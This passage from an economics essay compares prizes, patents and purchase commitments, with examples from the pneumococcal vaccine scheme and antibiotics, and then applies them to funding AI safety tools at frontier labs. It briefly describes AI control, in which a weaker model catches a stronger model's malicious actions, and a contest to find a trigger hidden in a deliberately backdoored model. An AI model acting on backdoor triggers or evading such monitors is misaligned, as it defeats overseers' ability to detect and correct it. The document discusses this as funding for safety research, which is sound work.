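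Williams reports a similar study of Japan by Tom Nicholas. Organisers there had awarded 1.2 million mostly honorary prizes by 1911, and Nicholas found that prizes raised patenting by about 30 percent. Here too, inventors could win prizes and still hold patents.

### Inventors who preferred a patent

The Royal Society of Arts in London had a stricter rule in its early years. It refused to give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between the two. In *Prestige and Profit*, which covers 1750 to 1850, the economic historian Zorina Khan matched several thousand of the society's awards with patent records. Inventors with commercially valuable products usually patented them and ignored the prizes. Prizes also tended to go to areas where fewer important discoveries later appeared. The society eventually called its efforts "futile" and began to lobby for a stronger patent system.

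Shavell and van Ypersele's optional reward would produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't refute their case for the reward. But it supports the earlier calculation that such a reward adds little when most of the value lies in a few inventions. The study concerns hidden value, and we can't determine from the society's records what the inventions cost to develop.

The longitude prize shows what can happen when a sponsor's terms are unclear. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but Brunt and colleagues recount that he waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. At least in Harrison's view, the government did not keep its promise, as funders are assumed to do. A developer who knew this history would want a larger prize, or the money held in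 escrow.

Williams also describes a prize that depended mostly on sales. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical specification in 1993, but to receive most of the money it had to sell at least 250,000 units by 1997. It sold fewer and never received the prize. Many people blamed the refrigerator's high price. The sales condition protected the sponsors from paying for an unpopular product, and they didn't need to know its cost. But the condition left Whirlpool free to set a price that kept buyers away.

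The sponsor of the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight paid $10 million in 2004, while the 26 competing teams together spent more than $100 million, according to Brunt and colleagues. Some of that spending probably duplicated work, as models of open prizes predict, though losing teams may also have learned something they could use later. The total became public only after the work was done, too late to help set the prize.

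There is less evidence on buying an invention in order to release it. The usual example is the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. In 1839 the French government gave Louis Daguerre a pension in return for his secret process and made it public. Williams repeats Kremer's observation that many technical improvements followed, but nobody knows how fast photography would have improved if Daguerre had kept the secret. This was not quite a patent buyout, because he had no French patent. The pension was also not based on his development costs.

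### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The largest trial of an advance market commitment began in 2007, when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international alliance that supports vaccination in poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

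Under the terms described in Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), companies competed for ten-year contracts with a price cap of $3.50 a dose. The planners expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year could claim 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a subsidy on early doses. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, puts the subsidy at $3.50 on the first 21 percent of doses, which brought their price to $7.

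#### Coverage and lives saved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018, almost half the children in the 73 countries were getting all their doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine by 2020, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Some of those lives might have been saved without the commitment, so Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine's rollout with that of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported the rotavirus vaccine during a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and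 more than 12 million healthy years of life would have been lost.

The comparison depends heavily on one other vaccine, and the paper's three authors had helped design the scheme. *Unjournal Evals* notes that the paper did not go through full peer review and that its estimates of impact are spreadsheet calculations. The authors say they lack a valid estimate of what would have happened without the scheme.

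Two evaluations commissioned by Gavi also suggest, with similar caution, that the commitment helped. The *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found coverage three to four times that of two other vaccines at the same stage, but attributed this partly to other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. For the final evaluation, Gavi's evaluators interviewed 71 experts and made comparisons with three vaccines. They concluded that the commitment probably raised coverage and saved lives, though demand might have been high without it.

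#### What a life cost

Estimates of cost differ mainly in what they credit to the commitment. The table includes two rough calculations from the figures above.

| Estimate | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of vaccinating, compared with not vaccinating | $83 per healthy year of life | whether countries would have bought the vaccine anyway |
| $1.5 billion divided by 700,000 lives | about $2,100 per life | the same, and the cost of doses beyond the subsidy |
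| $1.5 billion divided by the 12 million healthy years from a faster rollout | $125 per healthy year of life | whether rotavirus is the right comparison |
| A critical estimate | $4,722 per child saved | how later price cuts and wider coverage would change it |

Kremer and colleagues take the $83 figure from a 2011 study. They argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that the scheme would have been worthwhile even with a small chance of speeding up its adoption. This is persuasive if the money would otherwise have done much less good, but less so if the donors could have bought the same doses for less, or bought another life-saving vaccine.

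#### Capacity for a vaccine that already existed

MSF's main objection is that the donors chose a disease for which a vaccine had been on sale since 2000. Poor countries lacked it because of its price. Kremer and colleagues agree that the target was close, since versions covering the strains common in developing countries were already in late trials. The final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on the products in development. The commitment did encourage manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which made the vaccine cheaper to supply.

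The scheme is therefore evidence that a promise to buy can get factories built. It did not test whether such a promise can get a new product invented, which matters more for a detector that hospitals can download. Kremer and colleagues suggest that politics favors targeting products that are almost ready, because their makers have more reason to lobby for a commitment and politicians like results while they are still in office.

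Supply also fell short at first. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. It blames the two manufacturers for building only enough capacity to meet contracts based on low forecasts. According to the final evaluation, however, the demand forecasts were too optimistic, which reduced the manufacturers' confidence. Both accounts may be right about different years. Shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were worse, according to Kremer and colleagues.

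#### A hidden cost that stayed hidden

The planners did not know the lowest price the manufacturers would accept. MSF complains that the companies never disclosed their costs and that 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, the only two suppliers until late 2019. It thinks a price below $3.50 would probably have been enough. Some evidence supports this. Both companies kept supplying after the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have taken part for less. At 160 million doses a year, every 50 cents above the lowest acceptable price costs $80 million a year.

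Kremer and colleagues reply that overpaying was safer than underpaying. If the offer is too low, the companies refuse and children die, so the donors should pay more than they expect the vaccine to cost. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4 percent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price, though that figure depends on how much good the money could do elsewhere. Similarly, if the detector in the model were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the philanthropist's best prize would rise from 50 to 100, enough to attract even the most expensive developer.

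Manufacturing cost can also understate the lowest price a company will accept, because the company may fear that richer customers will ask for the same price. The US government was paying $137 a dose in 2019, and lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more. The revenue a company fears losing this way is part of its hidden cost, and would not show up in an audit of its factory.

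Competition came late. The Serum Institute of India qualified in 2019 with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2 a dose for low-income countries, and received $75 million from the fund in 2020. Reserving money for later entrants may have helped attract the company, but it also had substantial direct funding for its research.

The standard assumptions about promises and verification held up fairly well. The donors paid as agreed, and the World Health Organization set the criteria for an acceptable vaccine. But the manufacturers kept their exclusive rights, so the scheme capped the vaccine's price instead of releasing it free. Gavi says three manufacturers have promised more than 1.65 billion doses through 2029.

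Many children still don't receive the pneumococcal vaccine. Stop Pneumonia's *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025) estimates that wider coverage in 20 countries could save another 120,000 children's lives. Thirteen of the 20 are eligible for Gavi's financial help, so a subsidy alone has not been enough. Chen et al. (2024), in *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness*, also find many preventable deaths in countries that introduced the vaccine late or reached few children. Gavi and the Gates Foundation funded that study.

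### Exclusive rights over genes

Sequenced genes are like safety tools in that other researchers can build on them at almost no extra cost. Around 2000, Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. Celera controlled access to its sequences through contracts until the public project sequenced the same genes and released the data for free. Williams found that these restrictions appear to have reduced both later research on the genes and the number of genetic tests based on them. In a later review of this result and related studies of patents in the life sciences, she put the typical reduction at about 30 percent.

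Gene patents don't seem to have had the same effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications, which make approval partly a matter of luck. They found that, on average, patents had no sizeable effect on later research or genetic tests.

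One possible explanation is that a patent publishes what it protects, while Celera's contracts limited who could see and share the data. Patents may also have been easier to license than critics feared. The biologist George Church argued this by pointing to the hundreds of patents in a mobile phone, each of which earns a few pennies per sale. But Williams cites the drug company Bristol-Myers, which said in 2001 that it had dropped research on more than 50 cancer-related proteins because of conflicts over gene patents.

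The difference could change the case for a prize for the tamper detector. Suppose later tools based on the detector would add 40 of value if everyone could study it. If an exclusive right reduced this by 30 percent, society would lose 12 in addition to the deadweight loss of 25, and the loss per dollar of the developer's profit would rise from 0.5 to 0.74. If the right had no effect on later tools, as with gene patents, the loss per dollar would stay at 0.5. A detector that runs on a private server, where nobody can inspect it, is more like Celera's data than like a published patent.

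These studies measure the harm an exclusive right does once the knowledge exists. They can't show whether Celera would have sequenced the genes for a prize or how large that prize would have had to be, and a funder couldn't learn Celera's costs from them.

### Antibiotics

Antibiotics come closest to being a single product funded by both prizes and exclusive rights. Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it. A valuable drug may therefore have few sales, in which case an exclusive right to sell it is a poor reward.

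The United Kingdom pays for some antibiotics by subscription. In 2022 the health service in England agreed to pay about £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much it used. The UK-wide scheme that followed in 2024 pays between £5 million and £20 million a year for each antibiotic, depending on how it scores against published criteria. The payment is like a prize in yearly instalments. It depends on the drug's estimated value, so the health service doesn't need to know what the drug cost to develop.

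In 2023 the European Commission proposed rewarding companies that develop important new antibiotics with a transferable exclusivity voucher. Each voucher would give one medicine an extra year of data protection, which delays competition from cheap copies. The company could use the voucher on any of its medicines or sell it to another company. In 2025 the EU's member governments backed a ban on using vouchers for medicines with more than €490 million in yearly sales.

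The voucher needs no public budget, but patients and insurers pay for it through the price of the buyer's drug. Suppose an extra year of protection is worth €300 million to one drug company and €200 million to the next-highest bidder. The first company can buy the voucher for slightly more than €200 million. Patients and insurers then pay €300 million more for its drug, and the antibiotic's developer gets about two thirds of that. Any deadweight loss falls on patients who need the buyer's drug. The subscription avoids this by using tax money, though raising that money has its own cost.

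Neither method reveals the developer's cost, and neither has a long enough record to show how many new antibiotics it will produce. The two also differ in size and operate in different health systems, so their later results won't be directly comparable.

### Prizes in AI safety and security

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, came closer than most prizes to the model of paying developers and releasing their work freely. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA awarded $29.5 million in all, including $8.5 million to the three winners of the final, and required prize-winning teams to publish their systems under open-source licences.

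In the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws that DARPA had planted and repaired 43 of them. Planting the flaws made success easy to verify. The systems also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, which is some evidence that they were not merely tuned to the test. Because publishing code doesn't ensure that anybody uses it, DARPA set aside further money to help teams adapt their systems for software used in critical infrastructure.

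Before awarding the final prize, DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each at the start and seven semi-finalists $2 million each, which helped teams that could not afford to wait. It reported that the systems cost about $152 per task to run in the final, but the cost of developing them remained private.

The Inverse Scaling Prize is an older and smaller example. In 2022 its organisers offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might warn of problems in future systems. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, but withheld the $100,000 grand prize and all the second prizes. Researchers later found that even larger models improved again on several of the winning tasks. Withholding the larger prizes saved the funder from overpaying, but the later findings show how quickly a judgment of value can become outdated in this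 field. The prizes did not depend on what a submission cost to produce, so the organisers did not need to know that cost.

Some funders pay for safety tests. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, divided $250,000 among eight benchmarks in its SafeBench competition in 2025. A benchmark is easy to share, so the winners lose little by releasing it for free. But researchers also publish benchmarks for academic credit, so some of the winning work might have appeared without the prize money.

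A recent contest closely resembles a small version of the tamper detector problem. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in an AI model they had deliberately modified. Because they had planted the trigger, they could check any answer with certainty. But a method that finds one trigger may fail on every other model, so a prize for a general detector would still need the larger withheld test described earlier.

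### Proposals for larger prizes

In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Delaney argues for paying more safety researchers after they succeed. He sorts targets mainly by whether anyone can verify success. He thinks the most promising are tools for checking how people use computing hardware. One idea is to commit to buying devices that let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. A funder could specify what such a device must do and what it may cost.

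He also sees possibilities in AI control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. A funder could require a weaker model to catch a stronger one's malicious actions at a set level of reliability and within a set computing budget. He is pessimistic about writing precise conditions for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A prize of billions for "solving" alignment would need a diverse panel of researchers to agree that somebody had done so. The assumption that results can be verified therefore fails for the largest prize.

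Delaney acknowledges that contestants may exploit badly written conditions, keep useful results to themselves and repeat each other's work. Prizes for partial results could reduce secrecy and repeated work if winners had to share what they learned.

Some critics doubt that the amount of prize money matters much. In a comment on the forum version of OscarD (2026), a reader named Austin, who supports experiments with prizes, argues that organisers underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He thinks a popular book-review contest has been better at finding talent than some highly paid essay prizes. This is one person's impression, but it fits the English farm shows, where medals did more than money. Another reader replies that money can help a new prize gain prestige. Neither point settles how to fund a tool that costs millions to build, because its developers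 still need money for computing power.

Another objection is that prizes may not suit safety problems where each attempt gets a clear score. AI systems are increasingly good at improving a solution when they have such a score, so the funder might do better to buy computing time and let them work on the problem. That would leave prizes for problems where the goal is clear but the route is not, and where a score gives little guidance along the way.

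Delaney suggests that donors with fast-growing investments should prefer to pay later, which could more than double what their money buys. A reader objects that this works only if the donor earns a higher return than the developer could. Suppose a developer needs 60 today and the donor's money doubles in a year. The donor could set aside 30 now and pay 60 next year. But if the developer could also double its money in a year, it would want 120 to wait, and the donor would have to set aside 60 now, the same amount as paying today.

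The most ambitious suggestion from Delaney's readers is a $1 billion prize for having made things go well. For each of ten years, juries would judge that year's work ten times, after delays of one to ten years, and award $10 million each time. Nobody would have to specify the useful tools in advance, and later juries would know more about which ones had mattered. But developers would have to guess what future juries will value, and many would have to pay for their work years before the largest part of any reward arrived. The funder would learn much more about the tools' value than a committee can today, but would learn nothing about what they cost to develop.

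## How private frontier labs differ from the standard developer

The developer in most of the theory builds one tool, hands it over or sells it, and has no other business. A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, fits that description badly. It would use the tamper detector on its own models and build it with the people and chips that also make its products. It would also compete with some of the organisations that want the detector. (Amounts in the examples are hypothetical and in thousands of dollars, unless they are given in full.)

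### Tools the lab wants for itself

In the standard setting, the developer is separate from the users. But a lab that builds a detector benefits from it directly, because customers trust its models more or it avoids an accident. If this private benefit is *b*, the lab's net cost is *c − b*, and it builds whenever *c − b* ≤ *R*, where *R* is the prize. With no prize, it builds if the cost is at most *b*.

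Suppose a detector is worth 100 in total, 30 of which goes to the lab, and its development cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. We assume for now that the lab publishes whatever it builds. Without a prize, there is a 30 percent chance that the lab builds the detector. A prize of 40 raises that chance to 70 percent, and the funder pays 28 on average. But 12 of that 28 goes to a lab that would have built the detector anyway. Funders use the term "additionality" for what would not have happened without them.

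The earlier formula for the best prize becomes

*v − b = (1 + λ)R + λF(R + b)/f(R + b)*.

At *λ* = 0.3, the best prize falls from 62.5 to about 38, and offering it adds 11.6 to expected welfare. A funder that overlooked the private benefit and still offered 62.5 would add only 6.9.

An exclusive right also rewards a lab that would have built the tool anyway, and users pay for that reward. A lab's private benefit therefore affects how large the reward should be more than whether it should be a prize or an exclusive right. However, private benefit can make an exclusive right sufficient when it otherwise would not be. A right worth 50 would not attract an outside developer with a cost of 70, but it can attract a lab whose cost is 40 after subtracting its private benefit.

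The funder can't observe *b* either, though it can sometimes guess whether *b* is large. Trout argues that labs already have good reason to prevent frequent, minor accidents. A lab that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers from its rivals. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, particularly for a start-up that has to show investors fast growth.

As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples of such research included biased decisions by AI systems, that share stayed about the same, but fewer respondents wanted "much more". Trout infers that the catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The survey is only indirect evidence for this, because it measures opinions about priorities and not what labs spend. Trout also cites OpenAI disbanding the team that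 worked on controlling future superhuman systems. If he is right, a prize for reducing invented facts would mostly pay for work already under way, and a prize for preventing rare disasters would add more to what labs already do.

### Why a model provider may do too little

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a gap even for ordinary accidents. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each company then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for customers.

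The provider's training helps every company, but the provider earns money from it only through higher fees, which capture only part of each company's gain. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and must quadruple its training to double the benefit to the companies. If the companies also do some training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does a quarter of the training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Because each company negotiates alone, they don't jointly pay for more training, even though doing so would leave them better off.

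This shortfall does not necessarily make the chatbots less safe, because companies that do some training themselves make up exactly what the provider leaves out. But each company repeats work that the provider could have done once. In that case, a small reward for the provider would reduce the duplicated work without improving safety. Tsoy finds that subsidies to the companies raise safety when the companies already do some training, while subsidies to the provider raise it when the companies do none.

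Competition usually leads the companies to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot takes customers from rivals. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, whose victims may never have paid anyone a fee, so the provider's shortfall in safety training could be much larger there. He also assumes that everyone knows what safety training costs, and does not model a prize or an exclusive right.

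### Costs shared with capability work

A contract that repays part of a developer's costs requires a figure for what the tool cost. Frontier labs may be unable to provide one, even with honest accounting, because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful.

Suppose a capability project would cost 100 and a safety tool 60 if each were done separately, but they can share a training run that costs 40, so the lab does both for 120. The tool added only 20 to the lab's spending if the lab would have done the capability project anyway, but could be charged with the full 60 if not. The accounts show 120 in either case, so a funder that repays 60 may be paying 40 towards the capability project.

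A prize avoids this problem, just as it avoids padded bills. But the funder still has to guess the range of possible costs when it sets the prize, and joint work widens that range.

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of a lab's development costs to observe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. All three use the same chips, and a lab's logs can show how many chips each job used and for how long. A funder could reimburse the lab for compute and add a fixed sum for its other costs.

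For example, suppose the compute for a tool costs between 10 and 50 and the staff cost between 10 and 30, with every figure in each range equally likely. The funder must offer a flat prize of 80 to guarantee that the tool gets built, although the average cost is 50. If the funder instead repays the compute cost and adds a fixed 30, it pays 60 on average, and the lab's average information rent falls from 30 to 10.

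The saving depends on whether the funder can verify from the logs what the lab used its chips for. They record chip use, but a lab could label capability experiments as safety work, so the funder would need an auditor who can read the code. Repaying the lab in full also removes its reason to use computing time carefully, as the earlier comparison of cost-sharing contracts showed.

Paying for more compute may not improve safety much, either. Gan assumes that half of a lab's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Under these assumptions, a lab that quadrupled its safety compute would learn only 1.5 times as fast, so chip-hours would be a poor way for a funder to measure progress.

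### What the same chips could earn

The logs also omit the work the lab gave up. If a lab takes chips away from paying customers, its true cost includes the lost sales.

The largest labs have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year. In Gan's scenario, a lab uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. If a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue split its compute this way, each percentage point used to serve customers would bring in about $440 million a year. A safety project that took a tenth of a point from customers for a year would cost the lab about $44 million in sales. The loss would be smaller if the lab could rent more chips or had some idle, and larger if the chips would otherwise have trained a more profitable model.

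Existing prizes are small compared with such sums. A lab with revenue of $20 billion a year takes about 13 hours to bring in the $29.5 million that DARPA awarded in its AI Cyber Challenge, and less than seven minutes to bring in the $250,000 in the SafeBench competition. A $100 million prize, far larger than any mentioned so far for AI safety, would equal less than two days of revenue. Only the $1.5 billion vaccine commitment is comparable to a month's revenue.

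A prize of that size can still change a lab's decision when the lab's private benefit nearly covers the cost. It can also attract university groups and small companies, which give up much less by entering. But a funder that wants a lab to reassign many of its best engineers for a year should expect to pay what those engineers would have earned for the lab, which may be far more than their salaries. The funder can't see this part of the cost either, and even a lab that opened all its accounts would have to estimate it.

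### Secrecy instead of a patent

In the standard model, the funder decides whether to grant an exclusive right and how long it lasts. A lab can give itself exclusivity by keeping a tool on its own servers. The funder then can't shorten that exclusivity, charge renewal fees for it or cap the price. The lab also keeps secret what a patent would publish, which can hold back later research, as the gene studies suggest.

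Patents may also come too late, since they can take years, as Volvo's did. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that the White House economic official Ryan Baasch said in March 2026 that there were at least five frontier labs, and that every week one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark. In Gan's scenario, labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in only 18 months. A patent on a safety method could arrive after labs had stopped making the models it was for. A good testing method might outlast several generations of models, though, so rapid turnover on benchmarks doesn't prove that safety tools age as quickly.

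Because a lab can always keep its method secret, every prize that requires free release is in practice an optional reward. The prize has to exceed what secrecy would earn, which may not be much. If a detector would earn 50 over its useful life, but rivals will work out the method halfway through, secrecy is worth only 25. At *λ* = 0.3, paying 25 for the method's release wastes 7.5. Under linear demand, keeping it secret until rivals work it out would waste 12.5.

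The terms of such a prize have to specify what the lab must disclose. Otherwise, a lab could publish a paper that describes a detector only broadly and leaves out the data needed to rebuild it. Once the details are public, the lab can't take them back, so it will want the prize money in escrow before it discloses them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the legal risks for labs that cooperate, which suggests that even sharing details with a small group requires careful contracts.

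### When the other users are rivals

The standard developer wants as many customers as possible. A frontier lab may prefer that its competitors not have its safety tool, because the tool would make their products cheaper to run or easier to sell.

In Tsoy's model, a company's profit rises when its rivals' costs rise, and the effect is stronger when their products are similar. The table applies his profit formulas to two labs that sell close substitutes. A modest tool cuts each lab's cost of serving a customer, including the cost of accidents, from 40 to 30 percent of the most any customer would pay, and a decisive tool cuts it from 70 to 20 percent.

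| | Owner's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Modest tool, both labs use it | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Modest tool, only the owner uses it | 72.7 | 31.9 |
| Decisive tool, both labs use it | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| Decisive tool, only the owner uses it | 160.0 | 0 |

Sharing the modest tool costs its owner about 14 and gains the rival about 26, so the two can agree on a licence fee between those amounts. The rival would pay up to 76 for a licence to the decisive tool. Supplying it would cost the owner nothing, but the owner would lose 84 in profit by sharing it, so it does better to refuse and let the rival leave the market.

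A prize that requires free release has to cover this loss as well as the lab's net cost. Rivalry is a bigger problem for schemes that estimate a tool's value from bids. In Kremer's patent buyout, a lab might bid for the decisive tool mainly to keep it from competitors. The bid would then reflect the value of driving them out, and the funder would multiply that figure by its markup. If the lottery led to a sale, one lab would control a tool that every lab needs. A funder could bar labs from bidding, but it would lose the bidders who know most about the tool.

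Labs also have reasons to share safety tools. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys every lab's future profits. Suppose there are three labs, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and a tool removes a tenth of the danger at each lab that uses it. If only the owner uses the tool, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to 26.2 percent. If all three use it, the chance rises to 28.7 percent. Sharing therefore makes the owner almost 10 percent more likely to survive, and it will share the tool for free unless withholding it would raise its profits by more than that. But when the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, sharing improves the owner's chances by only 2 percent, so a lab that thinks catastrophe is unlikely has little reason to give its tools away.

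Trout adds that labs share a reputation. An accident at one could turn customers and governments against the whole industry, as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. This shared reputation also gives a lab a reason to help its rivals avoid disasters, but it lets a careless lab benefit from the care others take.

### Safety tools in a race

The prize in Gan's title is commercial leadership, which labs are more likely to win if they develop powerful AI early. Nobody in his model pays for safety tools. Three labs each choose how much compute to put into capability research. A lab keeps the whole gain from moving faster but counts only a third of the added danger.

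In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs put half their compute into research, take 18 months to reach the most advanced systems and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set every lab's research share at the single level that maximises their joint value, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. Gan attributes 39 to 91 percent of this difference in risk to the contest for leadership, depending on the order in which he removes the causes, with an average of 65 percent.

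The size of the effect depends on Gan's assumptions. He sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half their compute on research, and he takes the 75 percent figure from another group's scenario. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the difference on average.

In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent increase in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements he tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. When deciding what to pay for a tool that makes safety research more productive, a funder that accepted these figures would take roughly a quarter to a third off the tool's value.

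*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper, models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Racing remains a stable outcome even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. The firms may instead hold back, because each knows that speeding up would start a race. Since the model assumes a fixed rate of safety progress, it can't show whether prizes or exclusive rights would increase that rate.

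Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. He calls this an ideal form of open source. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. The result is also about capability findings, so it gives no reason to think that paying labs to publish safety tools would slow the race.

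Neither Gan nor Tsoy tests the choice between prizes and exclusive rights when only the lab knows its costs. Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety and leaves customer income out of what labs try to maximise, so he can say little about what safety work costs them. Tsoy lets companies choose how much to spend on safety, but his model has no hidden costs or catastrophic accidents. A model that tested this choice would need labs that choose both their speed and their safety work, and a funder that can't see what the safety work costs.

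### Access for outside developers

Many tools can be tested fairly only on the models they will protect. An outside team can develop a detector on models that anyone can download, but it can't tell whether the detector works on a lab's newest model unless the lab lets the team test it there. The assumption that a third party can verify the result therefore holds only if the lab cooperates.

Some outsiders have gained access. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that labs take in independent evaluators, who would have access much like an employee's to a lab's systems and training, according to Holland & Knight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement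 that six companies signed that month, calls for an independent auditor or evaluator (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

These arrangements let outsiders check the labs, but they don't necessarily help a small company test its own detector. An evaluator already inside a lab could run the detector and report the score, but would need permission and enough independence to report that a rival's tool beat the lab's own.

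Access determines how many developers can compete. In the earlier auction example with *λ* at 0.3, expected welfare was 49.5 with two teams and 31.25 with one. If the lab is one of the two teams and can shut out the other by refusing access, refusal lowers expected welfare by about 18. The lab has a motive to refuse because its expected rent is 19.5 as the only developer and 11.4 when it competes. Paying it a little over 8 for access would remove that motive but reduce welfare by about 2.4. If the lab also fears leaks or embarrassing results, it will ask for more.

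If outsiders can't access the labs' private models, a prize open to everyone is in effect open only to the labs. A funder can avoid this by securing access for outsiders before it announces the competition, or by choosing tools that they can test fully on public models.

### What the labs have done so far

Labs have given away a good deal of safety work. Trout describes the history of one example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped publish the method in 2017, and companies have since refined it for their own products. It makes models more pleasant to use as well as safer, so the labs benefited greatly themselves and needed no prize.

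In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour in other models. The same month OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and use to sort content according to a written safety policy. Both releases fit the rivalry example. A competitor with a better testing program may avoid an accident but is unlikely to take many customers from the lab that released the program. Outside users can also find faults and suggest improvements.

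These examples are weak evidence about what labs withhold, because outsiders can count the tools a lab publishes but not the ones it keeps. If labs release minor tools and keep important ones, the public record will make them look more generous than they are.

Patents appear to matter less than secrecy for frontier labs. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only for defence, which limits its power to exclude others by suing. The pledge doesn't oblige it to publish a method or let anyone else run one. A patent buyout would therefore achieve very little unless the lab also handed over its code and data.

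Labs also buy companies that make safety tools. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software tests AI applications for weaknesses. The hope of selling to a lab can encourage outside developers much as a prize does, and a lab can probably judge a tool's quality better than a foundation could. But the price depends on what the tool is worth to that buyer, and the buyer's rivals may then depend on it for updates. A funder can reduce this risk by paying for permanent free release before any lab makes an offer. Copies already released under an open licence stay available, although the new owner decides whether to keep improving its own version.

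### When AI does the research

AI systems can do part of the work of building safety tools, so development costs could change quickly. In one small example, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper and to write the simulation code, then checked the results himself. Holland & Knight report that one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was that AI already helps build its successors, which shortens the time between generations of models, and safety research fails to keep up.

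A fixed prize can become too large when development costs fall. The best prize was 62.5 when costs ran from 0 to 100. If automation halves every cost, a prize of 50 always gets the tool built, and a funder that still offers 62.5 overpays by 12.5.

Developers may also wait for costs to fall. Suppose a detector costs 60 to build today and will cost 30 in six months, and its use over the next 18 months is worth 100, spread evenly. Waiting six months saves 30 but loses 33 worth of use, so society is better off if the lab builds now. With a flat prize of 62.5, however, the lab makes 2.5 by building now and 32.5 by waiting. The funder can correct this by reducing the prize each month by the value lost to the delay, about 5.6. After six months the prize would be about 29, and the lab would no longer gain by waiting.

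Labs can use their most capable models before anyone else, so their costs may fall first. That would leave outside teams less able to compete and make the auction results above too optimistic. Offering outsiders computing time or early access to the same models would narrow the gap. If computing replaced much of the staff time, more of the cost would appear in the logs, and contracts that repay part of the cost would work better.

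Gan's model allows safety research to become more productive as AI improves, but his calculations hold that productivity constant along each path. The calculations don't show whether automated safety research would keep pace with automated capability research.

### Who should pay

Unlike other funders, a government can require testing or make outside access a condition of its contracts. So far the US government has relied on voluntary agreements with the labs.

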